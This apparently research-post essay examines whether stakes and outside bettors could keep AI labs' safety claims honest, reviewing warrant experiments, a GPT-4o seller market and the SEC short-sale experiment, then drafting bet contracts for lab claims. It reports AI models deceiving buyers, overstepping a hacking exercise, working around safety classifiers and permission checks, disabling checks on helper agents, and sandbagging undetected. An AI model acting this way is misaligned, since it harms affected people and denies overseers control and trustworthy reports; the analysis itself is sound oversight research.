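In *There are natural scores*, a reply to Shafer, Greenland (2021) asked for real examples with a justified choice of bet and some doubt about how the data arose. The bet here is easy to justify because it follows from the rate she suspects, but the doubt about the data is harder to dismiss. The 765 answers must be independent random draws, and Broadwater (2026) warns in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that repeated answers from a deployed system may be correlated, for example because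 of temporary server conditions. If they are, the 765 answers provide less evidence than 765 independent ones would.

### Testing with fewer answers

Repeating requests to a model can be very cheap. Broadwater put the cost of collecting 50 answers to each of 225 requests, and having an AI model grade them, at about $0.95 for small models. At that price, 77,500 answers would cost less than $7. Frontier models cost more. At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, sending 77,500 requests of the length Broadwater assumed would cost about $370, before paying for the answers or the grading. Evidence is more likely to cost around $50,000 when people have to do the grading or when each test is a long task.

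In Broadwater's results, the failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Of 9,000 answers from GPT-OSS 20B, 1.3% were harmful. Counting answers without a clear refusal as failures raised the rate to 1.7%, and adding gibberish raised it to 7.8%. The choice of definition changed the rate sixfold, far more than a 10% tolerance band allows.

Park and colleagues' method reduces the amount of human grading. An AI judge grades many answers, people grade a few, and the method uses the answers graded by both to correct the judge's bias. It also adjusts how much it relies on the judge. In a simulation, it relied on the judge heavily when the judge agreed with people 99% of the time, about half as much at 90%, and hardly at all at 70%.

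The researcher can also get by with fewer answers if she tests where failures are likely. Suppose her 3% failure rate comes entirely from one kind of fraud request that makes up 5% of the set. The model then fails on 60% of those requests, whereas an overall rate of 1% would allow at most 20%. Telling 60% from 20% takes about eight answers, compared with 228 drawn from the whole set. However, she has to know what share of the set these requests make up. If the model failed on 15% of them and on nothing else, its overall rate would be 0.75%, which still satisfies the lab's claim.

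Zhou and colleagues built their 2026 method for testers who don't know in advance where the weak spot is. The tester bets against whichever group of cases looks worst so far, sees the result, updates her guess and chooses again. Their best version also adjusts the assumed failure rate as results come in and spreads its bets over different starting times, so that a slow start doesn't use up all the money. A parallel set of bets tests whether the tester's strategy will find a weak group at all. The audit can end in a failure at any time, but in a pass only after the tester has used an agreed number of tests.

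In simulations with science questions, where the model was worse at chemistry, this version detected weak groups more often than the other adaptive versions. Some audits reached a conclusion after only 20 answers, compared with 15 to 25 for a tester who already knew the weak spot. Zhou and colleagues also tried it on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive tester learned to concentrate on the poor categories and needed fewer notes than every other method except one that was given those categories from the start.

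These savings don't carry over directly to a claim of 0.01%. The experiments looked for groups that made up at least 5% of cases, and the clinical test counted a group as weak if accuracy fell below 83%. Failures that common show up quickly. Even so, testers with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that did have a weak group. Testers who deliberately choose hard cases also can't estimate the average failure rate unless they know how common those cases are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

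Choosing test questions strategically doesn't always help, even when the goal is to measure an average. Hsu and Shekhar used the records of earlier models to choose the most informative questions for a new one in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). On several simulated benchmarks, picking questions at random did as well or better. If a selection rule almost never picks certain questions, the tester has to keep her bets small in case one of them comes up, so her evidence grows slowly.

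For very rare failures, altering the model gives the largest reduction in the number of answers that must be sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shifts a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. It then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model, so an answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

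That accuracy may not hold everywhere. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tried the method on three categories of harmful request, with 1,024 samples, and found average errors of 31%, 44% and 129%. Their own method copies half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drops some of the others, with weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Its errors were smaller, at 14% to 26%, but still exceeded a 10% tolerance band. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which the lab has but outsiders betting against a closed model don't. The lab can therefore learn its true failure rate with much less effort than the people betting against it.

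Angell and colleagues also found that the rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on a request's wording. When they had another model rephrase a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A bettor who tests with her own paraphrases may therefore measure a different rate from the one the lab claimed.

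### Events that happen only once

Kraft's bettors had a record of past blocks, but some of the most important safety claims concern events with no such record. Suppose a lab says there is a 0.1% chance that someone will steal its newest model's weights this year, and an outsider thinks the chance is 1%. A theft would multiply her imaginary dollar by ten, still short of 20. A year without a theft would multiply it by 0.991, so it would hardly count against her. It would take about 331 such years in a row for the evidence to favor the lab's figure over hers by 20 to 1.

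She can still bet if she has heard something about the lab's security or distrusts its reasoning, and she may be right. But other bettors will learn very little from the result about whether 0.1% was too low, so they cannot raise their stakes until the skew disappears, as Kraft's bettors do. If a lab made hundreds of such claims, outsiders could use its record to judge whether its estimates were too low on average. But the lab could keep that record respectable by reporting minor risks accurately and misreporting the one that mattered.

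## Have stakes and outside bettors made people report more truthfully?

Nobody has tried Kraft's rule on real producers, so the evidence comes from similar arrangements. In some experiments, speakers or sellers put up money that a successful challenger wins, and stock markets have long let outsiders bet against companies by short selling. The experiments mostly suggest that stakes make people report more truthfully, but in each of them somebody knew the truth in advance or learned it soon afterwards. The stock-market evidence is stronger on whether short sellers find false reports than on whether the threat of short selling prevents them.

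### Stakes on shared news

A truth warrant is money that a speaker chooses to put in escrow behind a claim and loses to anyone who successfully challenges it, much like a truth bounty. Nichols (2025), in *Truth warrants*, tested the idea in three experiments with 5,277 people who read news headlines. No real challengers took part. Nichols knew which headlines were true because he took the false ones from fact-checking sites and the true ones from established news outlets, so he could pay or charge people automatically.

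In the first experiment, 1,490 social-media users each saw 20 headlines and chose which to share. They earned five cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost five cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. These payments imitated a platform that rewards attention. Some users could only share a headline or skip it. Others could also label it as true, with no penalty if they were wrong. The rest could also label it as true, but they gained ten cents if they were right and lost ten if they were wrong. In the third experiment, with 1,784 people, Nichols dropped the free label and added a group whose choices earned them nothing.

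The table shows how many true headlines people shared for every false one.

| What participants could earn | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not tested | 1.31 |
| Money for interesting headlines | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The same, with a free label | 1.00 | not tested |
| The same, with money at stake on the label | 1.64 | 1.48 |

In the first experiment, letting people vouch for headlines with a label backed by money raised the share of true headlines they passed on by 24 percentage points, compared with having no label, and cut the share of false ones by 8 points. A free label raised true sharing by 10 points and left false sharing unchanged. Inviting people to vouch therefore produced about two-fifths of the gain in true sharing, but false sharing fell only when money was at stake.

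Compared with unpaid people, those with money at stake shared a slightly better mix of true and false headlines. But they also shared 16 percentage points more of the false ones, because they still earned money for sharing interesting headlines. The stakes mostly counteracted a temptation that the experiment itself had introduced. People who faced that temptation without stakes may still be the right comparison for AI labs, which face a similar temptation if flattering safety claims win customers.

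Nichols's payments were also more generous than an escrow. In a real warrant scheme, an honest speaker only gets her money back. Under Nichols's payments she gained ten cents, so she could expect to gain by labelling any headline she thought more likely true than not. Some of the increase in true sharing may be due to this bonus. Kraft's honest producer also makes a profit, but only when somebody bets.

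A bigger difference is that the participants didn't know which headlines were true. They judged fairly well, and were 19 points more likely to label a true headline than a false one and no more likely to label headlines that suited their politics. People with money at stake also took slightly longer over each headline, about 9.6 seconds against 8.7 with the free label, though this explained only a small part of the improvement. The experiment shows that stakes make people more careful about claims they are unsure of. It didn't test people who knew a claim was false, and a lab that understates its failure rate may know that its figure is false.

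Stakes also made headlines seem more accurate to readers. In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. True headlines scored 5.05 on average without a label and 5.41 when readers learned that someone had staked money on them. The average for false headlines also rose, from about 2.12 to 2.41. Telling readers only that someone had shared a headline made no measurable difference. A lab that staked money on a false figure might gain undeserved trust in the same way if nobody had yet bet against it.

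### A market where buyers find out

In Nichols's experiments, the speaker faced a computer that already had the answer. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports an experiment in which people had to start the challenges themselves. The 250 participants, all in the United States, were split equally between two online markets. In both, buyers played up to seven rounds. In each round they saw seven products, all advertised as high quality, and each seller's record of thumbs up and thumbs down. In one market, sellers could also back the claim of high quality with money held in escrow.

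A buyer learned a product's true quality after paying. If a warranted product was poor, she could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and collect the escrow. The long-term plan was for a jury of other users to judge these challenges, but in the experiment a program that knew the true quality decided them all without error.

Over 5,208 valid rounds of play, a warranted product sold about 0.309 more units per round than an unwarranted one, and each extra point of a seller's net rating added about 0.162 units. The paper concludes that warrants are nearly twice as effective as reputation, but this compares having a warrant with gaining only one rating point. On the same estimates, two more thumbs up would add 0.325 units, slightly more than a warrant.

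These figures also describe what buyers wanted and give little evidence of whether sellers became more honest. One passage mentions human sellers, but the results describe all 250 people as buyers. The sellers were programs with fixed strategies. One cheated every time, one was always honest and always posted a warrant, and one offered good products for two rounds and then poor ones until it made a sale. Losing money could not deter a program written to cheat. The paper concludes that false claims became rarer, but a note left in the draft marks that sentence as still needing statistical testing.

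Buyers in the market with warrants were worse off overall. Warranted products cost 20% more and buyers had no extra money to spend, so total sales were 11.4% lower. Products without a warrant sold about 0.19 fewer units per round than similar products in the other market, which suggests that warranted products took some of their sales. Some buyers challenged true claims in the hope of winning the escrow, and lost their fees. A forced bet would attract such people too, but their losses would go to the honest producer.

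### Language models as sellers

An experiment can test whether stakes change what sellers do only if the sellers can choose. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024) played both the sellers and the buyers. Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and each version of the market ran five times. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 to make and sold for $3 if the seller described it honestly, or $8 if the seller claimed it was good. Sellers could warrant a claim of high quality by putting $8 in escrow, and buyers could challenge the claim by paying $1.

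The table shows what a seller earned per sale in this market and in the one with human buyers.

| Seller's choice | Human buyers | GPT-4o buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor product sold as good, no warrant | 8 | 6 |
| Good product, no warrant | 4 | 4 |
| Good product with a warrant | 6 | 4 |
| Poor product sold as good with a warrant, then challenged | 2 | −2 |

With ratings alone, the GPT-4o sellers made an average of 45.8 false sales per run. When they could also post warrants, the average fell to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. False sales therefore fell from about 13% of the total to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

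Lei and colleagues also work out when a warrant should deter cheating. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller who cheats with a warrant earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the honest seller's $4 once p is above a quarter. A challenge costs the buyer a $1 fee and can win $8, so it pays on average if the buyer thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the claim is false. Buyers in this market didn't have to guess, because they could see what they had bought.

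The sellers were much more honest than this theory predicts. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. With ratings alone, a seller who cared only about profit would have cheated every time, but GPT-4o cheated in only about one sale in eight. Similarly, the staking company Lido passed up thousands of profitable chances to skew Ethereum's random numbers.

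A profit-seeking seller would also have cheated every time in the market with warrants, by not posting any on his false claims. He would have kept his $6, and nobody could have challenged him. GPT-4o mostly failed to exploit this loophole, but a more capable model might well do so. Human sellers could too, unless buyers refused to buy anything without a warrant. A forced bet closes the loophole because the seller cannot make the claim without the stake. In the simulation, a seller who cheated and was challenged would always lose $2. In the market with human buyers, he would earn nothing if the price stayed at its unwarranted level of 10. An honest seller would earn 4 in either market.

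Lei and colleagues then tested the warrants under pressure by sending the sellers messages about rising platform fees, heavy debts or a price war, and letting them communicate with each other. With warrants, false sales fell to 0.0 per run under the fee messages and 1.0 under the debt messages. Under the price war, the average was 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, but individual runs varied by about seven false sales, so the difference is far too small to mean much. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war hurts because it squeezes the profit from honest selling. But the platform set all the prices, so the price war existed only in the messages and no seller's profit margin changed.

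The pressure tests also cast doubt on the main result. In the markets without warrants, sellers made 7.4 to 9.8 false sales per run, compared with 45.8 in the original experiment. The messages seem to have reduced cheating more than the warrants did, even though the messages didn't change what a seller earned by cheating. GPT-4o may have been responding to how the instructions described the market as much as to the money at stake.

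One result does favour escrow over reputation. In the market without warrants, all the sellers told Lei and colleagues that they planned to take advantage of the last rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. A seller with money in escrow can still lose it in the last round. An AI lab that is about to replace a model might be similar to a seller in the last rounds, because it no longer needs that model's reputation.

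In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) use what looks like the same 250-person marketplace experiment to argue that stakes limit deception by AI sellers. Lei and colleagues say that language models played the sellers in that experiment, but the working paper lists fixed scripts. The experiment would support the simulation's main result with real buyers if the sellers were language models, but it shows nothing about deterrence if they were scripts.

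### A live system that few people used

Outside the laboratory, such schemes have to attract people who are free to ignore them. *Decentralized Curation* (Tunçer, 2026) describes what happened to Truth Post, which went live in 2023. An author publishes an article and locks up a bond on a blockchain, and anyone can challenge the article by putting up their own money. Kleros, an online service that uses panels of jurors to settle disputes, decides who gets the bond.

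By 9 April 2026, Truth Post had recorded 16 transactions. Five published articles, three increased a bond, six concerned withdrawals and two were administrative. There was no sign of a challenge. Tunçer calls this an unsuccessful start and says there was too little activity to identify a cause. The system depended on one fragile website and could not pick out the articles that mattered to readers.

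Truth Post therefore offers no evidence on whether bonds make authors more truthful, but it does show that a working escrow and a panel of jurors are not enough to attract participants. A compulsory rule would have brought in authors, but it could not have made anyone look for mistakes.

In Tunçer's simulations, which use assumed figures, the results depend heavily on how often challengers find false claims. If five jurors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Someone who has already found a false claim can then expect to earn about 87% of the bond, after costs, by challenging it. But if challengers find only 35% of false claims, about two-thirds of false claims survive, even though each successful challenge is very profitable. Tunçer also limits the method to claims that public evidence could refute. This makes sense for news but would exclude much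 of what AI labs report about themselves.

### Short sellers as outside bettors

Stock markets easily attract bettors. A short seller borrows a company's shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return to the lender. If the company has been hiding bad news and the price falls when the news comes out, she keeps the difference. As with a forced bet, she doesn't need the company's consent.

The short seller's profit comes from the investors who bought the shares at the higher price, not from the company. The company's managers suffer only if they own shares or fear for their jobs. Nobody rules on whether the accounts were false, so whether she wins depends on whether the price falls. She therefore has to convince other investors, and a wrong accusation can still make her money if they believe it for long enough.

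Until it closed in early 2025, Hindenburg Research investigated companies for fraud or mismanagement, bet against their shares, and then took its findings to regulators and the press. Harper and Bambauer report that its founder, Nate Anderson, said its research had played a part in almost 100 civil or criminal charges. That is Anderson's own figure, and charges do not always lead to convictions. But the example shows how a bettor can be useful without being able to prove her case. Hindenburg needed only enough evidence to risk its money and persuade other investors, and officials with legal powers could then investigate further.

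According to a summary of earlier research by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), short sellers can identify manipulated earnings and fraud before the public learns of them. It is harder to find out whether fear of short sellers makes companies report more honestly, because deterred fraud leaves no record.

### An experiment on 3,000 companies

In July 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced an experiment under Regulation SHO that looked well suited to answering this question. The SEC ranked the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, by trading volume and chose every third one. From May 2005 to July 2007, it exempted those companies from rules that made short selling harder while a share's price was falling. Because the choice was effectively random, any later difference between the exempted companies and the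 rest should have come from the exemption or from chance.

The main rule on the New York Stock Exchange was the uptick rule. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, illustrate it with a share that last sold for $28.05 and now has a best bid of $28.00. An ordinary seller can accept that bid immediately, but a short seller has to offer her shares at $28.05 and wait for a buyer. The exemption allowed short sellers to accept the bid too.

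Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, found that the exempted companies reported their profits more cautiously. They reported lower discretionary accruals, the parts of profit that depend on managers' judgement, such as estimates of how many customers will pay their bills. They also became less likely to beat an earnings target by a tiny margin, which often suggests that someone has adjusted the figures. Both measures returned to their earlier levels when the experiment ended. Frauds that the exempted companies had begun before the experiment were also more likely to come to light.

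If this result is right, it is the closest thing to real-world evidence for forced bets. The SEC made it slightly easier for outsiders to bet against a company, and its managers became more careful with the numbers they reported, without anyone having to prove a particular statement false.

### Why the result is in doubt

Black and colleagues doubt that the exemption could have had this effect, because it hardly changed short selling. By 2005, the uptick rule delayed a short sale by minutes, while someone betting that a company has serious hidden problems may hold her position for a long time. Share prices moved in steps of one cent instead of 12.5 cents, so a short seller had to wait for a much smaller price rise. Nasdaq, the other main exchange, had a weaker version of the rule, and trading venues that handled about 40% of the volume in Nasdaq-listed companies didn't apply it.

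To see whether short selling increased anyway, Black and colleagues reconstructed the SEC's sample, with 985 exempted companies and 1,969 others. They compared short interest, the percentage of a company's shares that short sellers have sold and not yet bought back. During the experiment, short interest rose only 0.04 percentage points more in the exempted companies than in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no clear difference in share prices either.

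Fang and colleagues' explanation could hold even if short selling didn't increase, as long as managers feared it would. Black and colleagues looked for signs of this fear in the business press and in every comment letter the SEC received about the experiment and its proposal to abolish the rules. They found no objections from managers. By contrast, when accounting officials proposed in 1993 that companies count employee stock options as an expense, managers protested publicly and appealed to Congress. Black and colleagues accept that the managers' silence about the experiment doesn't prove they were unafraid.

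Black and colleagues also repeated the earnings test by Fang and colleagues, which compared each company's accruals with those of a company matched on the previous year's return on assets. Using the original data and code, they reproduced the published result, but it was no longer statistically significant when they matched on the current year's return on assets instead. They also found no significant change in their own, larger sample. If managers had really changed how they report profits, the result shouldn't depend on such a small choice of method.

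The return to earlier levels in 2007 is also puzzling, because the SEC ended the experiment by abolishing the old rules for everyone, not by reimposing them on the exempted companies. If easier short selling had made the exempted companies more careful, they should have stayed careful and the others should have become equally careful. Fang and colleagues' result would make sense if short sellers had concentrated on the exempted companies during the experiment and spread their attention more widely afterwards. However, Black and colleagues found no such concentration, and no relative rise in short interest in the other companies after the rules ended.

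More than 60 papers, including Fang and colleagues', have credited the experiment with indirect effects, such as changes in investment, executive pay, auditors' fees and spending on workplace safety. Black and colleagues re-examined four of the most prominent, including Fang's, and none of the main results was statistically significant in their sample. One of the four, by Grullon and colleagues, had reported that the share prices of small exempted companies fell in the two weeks before the announcement. The list of exempted companies wasn't public then, so it is hard to see what investors could have been reacting to.

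*Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have used this experiment to examine more than 400 outcomes. So many tests are bound to produce some false results. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, so 400 tests would be expected to produce about 20 significant results even if the exemption had affected nothing. Heath and colleagues also used actual company data to simulate a change in the law that affected 10 of 293 outcomes. Researchers who tested all 293 would find the 10 real effects and about 25 false ones.

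Heath and colleagues recommend a stricter standard as findings accumulate. A result's t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, usually has to exceed about 2. They would require 2.5 after five earlier findings and 3.0 after twenty. In the research on American state laws that made company takeovers harder, only 28 of 73 significant results met their stricter standard, and they report something similar for the short-selling experiment. How much this standard weakens Fang and colleagues' result depends on how many findings came before it, and Black and colleagues' objections are a more serious problem for that result.

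These results don't show that short selling fails to deter false reporting, because short sellers could bet against both groups of companies throughout, and the exemption saved them only a few minutes. A better test would compare companies that nobody could bet against with companies that anyone could. That is much closer to the change a forced-bet rule would bring to an AI lab's published claims.

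### Claims whose truth never comes out

Where stakes or bettors have worked, somebody could find out the truth without much trouble. Nichols knew which headlines were false before he began. Buyers in both markets already had the product when they decided whether to challenge. Corporate fraud is harder to see, but invented profits don't bring in cash, and the gap between reported profits and cash tends to become harder to hide. There is little evidence that stakes improve honesty when the truth stays hidden, and the payoffs in Lei and colleagues' market suggest why they might not.

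Suppose buyers in that market discovered a product's true quality only one time in five, and challenged every false claim they discovered. A seller who cheated with a warrant would earn an average of 6 − 0.2 × 8 = $4.40 per sale, more than the honest seller's $4, even though every challenge would succeed. A larger escrow could make up for the low rate of discovery.

Buyers could also challenge on suspicion alone, since the fee was only $1 and the judge always knew the answer. A cheap and infallible judge would make a forced bet work for almost any claim, even one that no bettor could test. Such a judge would also be the hardest part of these experiments to reproduce for an AI lab.

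Some claims about AI models resemble the products in these markets. If a lab wrongly says that its model rarely refuses harmless requests, customers will soon notice. They are much less likely to notice if a lab understates how often its model helps with harmful requests, because the people who receive that help asked for it and have no reason to complain.

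## Which safety claims can be written as bets?

To bet on a safety claim, a lab and an outsider need a contract that names an event, a sample, a model version, a judge and a deadline. Kraft's rule also requires a claimed probability, which sets the odds. Some of the claims labs published in 2026 include nearly all of these terms, and others almost none. Most of the claims fall into seven kinds.

| Kind of claim | Does the event repeat? | Who sees it? | Could a bettor collect? |
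|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on a defined set of requests | Yes, with each new request | Anyone who has the requests and the model | Yes |
| Benchmark score | Yes, with each new run | Anyone who has the test and the model | Yes |
| A safeguard resists attack | One success settles it | Whoever breaks the safeguard | Yes, if a judge accepts the attack |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Each new trial is another chance | The testers | Yes, if somebody pays for a trial that succeeds |
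| The model tends to behave well | Yes, but mostly out of sight | Mainly the lab's own monitors | Only for behaviour that somebody detects |
| The lab followed its own procedure | No, it has already happened | The lab's staff | Only if the lab opens its records |
| Catastrophic risk is low | Perhaps once | Everybody | Not after human extinction |

### Failure rates and benchmark scores

Failure rates are the easiest claims to bet on because they already contain the odds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's "robustness climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%" against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The claimed failure rate is therefore 0.21%. A contract might read:

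> By 31 March 2027, the judge runs GPT-6 Astra, in the version and configuration that OpenAI tested, on 1,000 new injection attacks of the same kind. The bettor wins if six or more succeed.

If OpenAI's figure is right, there is about a 2% chance that six or more attacks will succeed. With a house edge of 0.01, a $100 bet on that outcome could win about $3,200. If the true rate is twice the claimed one, the bettor wins about a quarter of the time and makes about $720 on average.

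Only OpenAI can produce more attacks "of the same kind", because it generated the originals with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Gray Swan, a company that builds similar tools, has also tested Astra, but different attacks could give a different rate. OpenAI would therefore have to give the judge some of its own attacks, preferably a random share that it had set aside before testing.

The model's name isn't enough to identify the version either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers variants of one model that had different safeguards. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in one test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused all along. A contract that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have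 paid either side, depending on which variant was tested.

Benchmark tests can also be repeated, but their scores don't come with odds. Suppose a lab reports that its model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. If that is the model's real accuracy, its score on 500 new questions of the same difficulty will fall below 77% about 4% of the time, so a bet on a score that low would pay about 18 to 1. If the real accuracy is 78%, the score will fall below 77% about 27% of the time, and a $100 bet at those odds will gain about $420 on average, so an exaggeration of two percentage points would be enough to attract bettors.

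Real claims about benchmarks are often messier. In agentic coding benchmarks, a model works through programming jobs by itself. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 does at least as well on them as Fable 5, for "roughly half the cost". A contract would have to replace "roughly" with a number:

> By 31 March 2027, the judge runs Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 five times each on a coding benchmark that the claim covers, using the effort settings in the card and the prices of 1 September 2026. The bettor wins if Fable 5.1 has a lower average score than Fable 5 or if its cost per task is more than 55% of Fable 5's.

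If the bet didn't fix prices as of a given date, Anthropic could win by cutting the price of Fable 5.1. The effort setting, which controls how much work the model does on a task, is easy to get wrong. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the setting for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, from "max effort" to "high effort". Older models can also change under the same name. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

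Some scores are for models that outsiders cannot run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses Model 2, an unreleased system that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders could bet on Model 2's score, but only Anthropic could rerun the test.

### Safeguards and missing capabilities

"We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak," Anthropic writes about Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something that its safeguards should block. Taken literally, the sentence describes Anthropic's own search, and somebody could find a critical jailbreak tomorrow without making it false. A bettor would want a contract about the safeguards themselves:

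> By 1 September 2027, someone shows the judge a jailbreak that is critical by the standard Anthropic used in September 2026 and that works on Fable 5.1 with the safeguards it had at release.

One example settles this bet, however many other attacks fail. But the claim gives no probability. If Anthropic meant that no such jailbreak was possible, p would be zero, and Kraft's formula with an edge of 0.01 would pay 100 to 1. An escrow of $1 million would cover $10,000 of stakes, so the bet would work like a $1 million prize with a $10,000 entry fee. Unlike Kraft's bettors, who can only watch what a miner does, these bettors could win by finding a jailbreak themselves. Fair odds would therefore depend on how hard people tried to find one as well as on how strong the safeguards were.

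A low failure rate offers little reassurance here, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attack had a 0.21% chance of success and the attacks were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for persistence in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, where Astra passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

The contract also has to define what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users after a decision by the US government. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, the government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for cyber vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since decided to let all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of what counted as a jailbreak in June may now be ordinary use.

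One success would also refute a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but each attempt is far more expensive. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", which a model would reach if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It made the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on two assignments, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Most of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. However, no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. That exercise could supply the event for a bet:

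> By 30 June 2027, 16 experts repeat the bacteriophage exercise with Mythos 5.2 on a new assignment. The bettor wins if independent graders give any report at least 5 out of 10 for feasibility.

The 5 is invented. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that it is unclear what kind of higher number would have changed it. The teams also had practical problems that came from the tools and the product, not necessarily from the model, so better elicitation might raise the same model's scores. If the bettor wins, the model can do what the contract describes, but if she loses, the experts may just not have got the most out of it.

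Even a high score may be disputed. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. A contract settled by the score would have paid the bettor, but one settled by Anthropic's verdict would not. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

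Betting on how the lab will later classify its own model avoids the expensive trial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. An outsider could bet that OpenAI will reclassify Sol within a year. Anyone could settle the bet by reading OpenAI's announcements, but the bet would mainly test what OpenAI was willing to announce.

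### How a model tends to behave

At the launch of Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This covered actions such as deceiving people and cooperating with misuse, and the evidence was an automated assessment. The comparison with an older model makes a contract possible:

> By 31 December 2026, the judge puts Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 through the same 1,000 audit scenarios. The bettor wins if graders who don't know which model they are grading flag Mythos 5 at least 1.5 times as often as Opus 4.8.

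On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results from a hacking exercise it had given Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the exercise took place on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

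These runs wouldn't have counted under the contract, because they weren't among its audit scenarios. To win money from them, a bettor would have had to name that kind of exercise in advance. AISI also no longer enables internet access by default, so a judge who followed its current practice would run a different test.

How often a model misbehaves depends on the situations people put it in, and there is no obvious set of situations to sample. When used inside Anthropic, the next model, Mythos 5.1, sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched helper agents with the checks disabled. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, a rate at least 2,000 times lower than the 21% in AISI's exercise. Both figures could be accurate, because the models and the situations were different.

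A judge could sample the monitored completions if Anthropic allowed it, but he could count only the misbehaviour that somebody recognised. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception. A bet against that finding could not pay unless someone detected the deception, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI later added a warning to its card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A distant deadline would help bettors a little, because better monitors might find missed misbehaviour in old logs.

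The test that settles the bet may also change the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score that high means readings from inside the model connected its sense of being in a test to something it chose to do. The paper criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they notice a test, labs will win bets they would have lost if the judge had watched ordinary use.

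### Whether the lab followed its own rules

OpenAI writes about Astra's use inside the company that "workloads that were not compliant with these safeguards were paused". The safeguards included monitoring of every Astra workload that used tools. An outsider who doubted the claim might want this contract:

> An auditor draws 1,000 tool-using Astra workloads at random from OpenAI's logs for the month before release. The bettor wins if any of them ran for more than an hour without the required monitoring.

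The contract allows an hour because OpenAI would still have kept its word if it had caught a workload after ten minutes and paused it. The events are in the past, so OpenAI can look up the answer before anyone bets.

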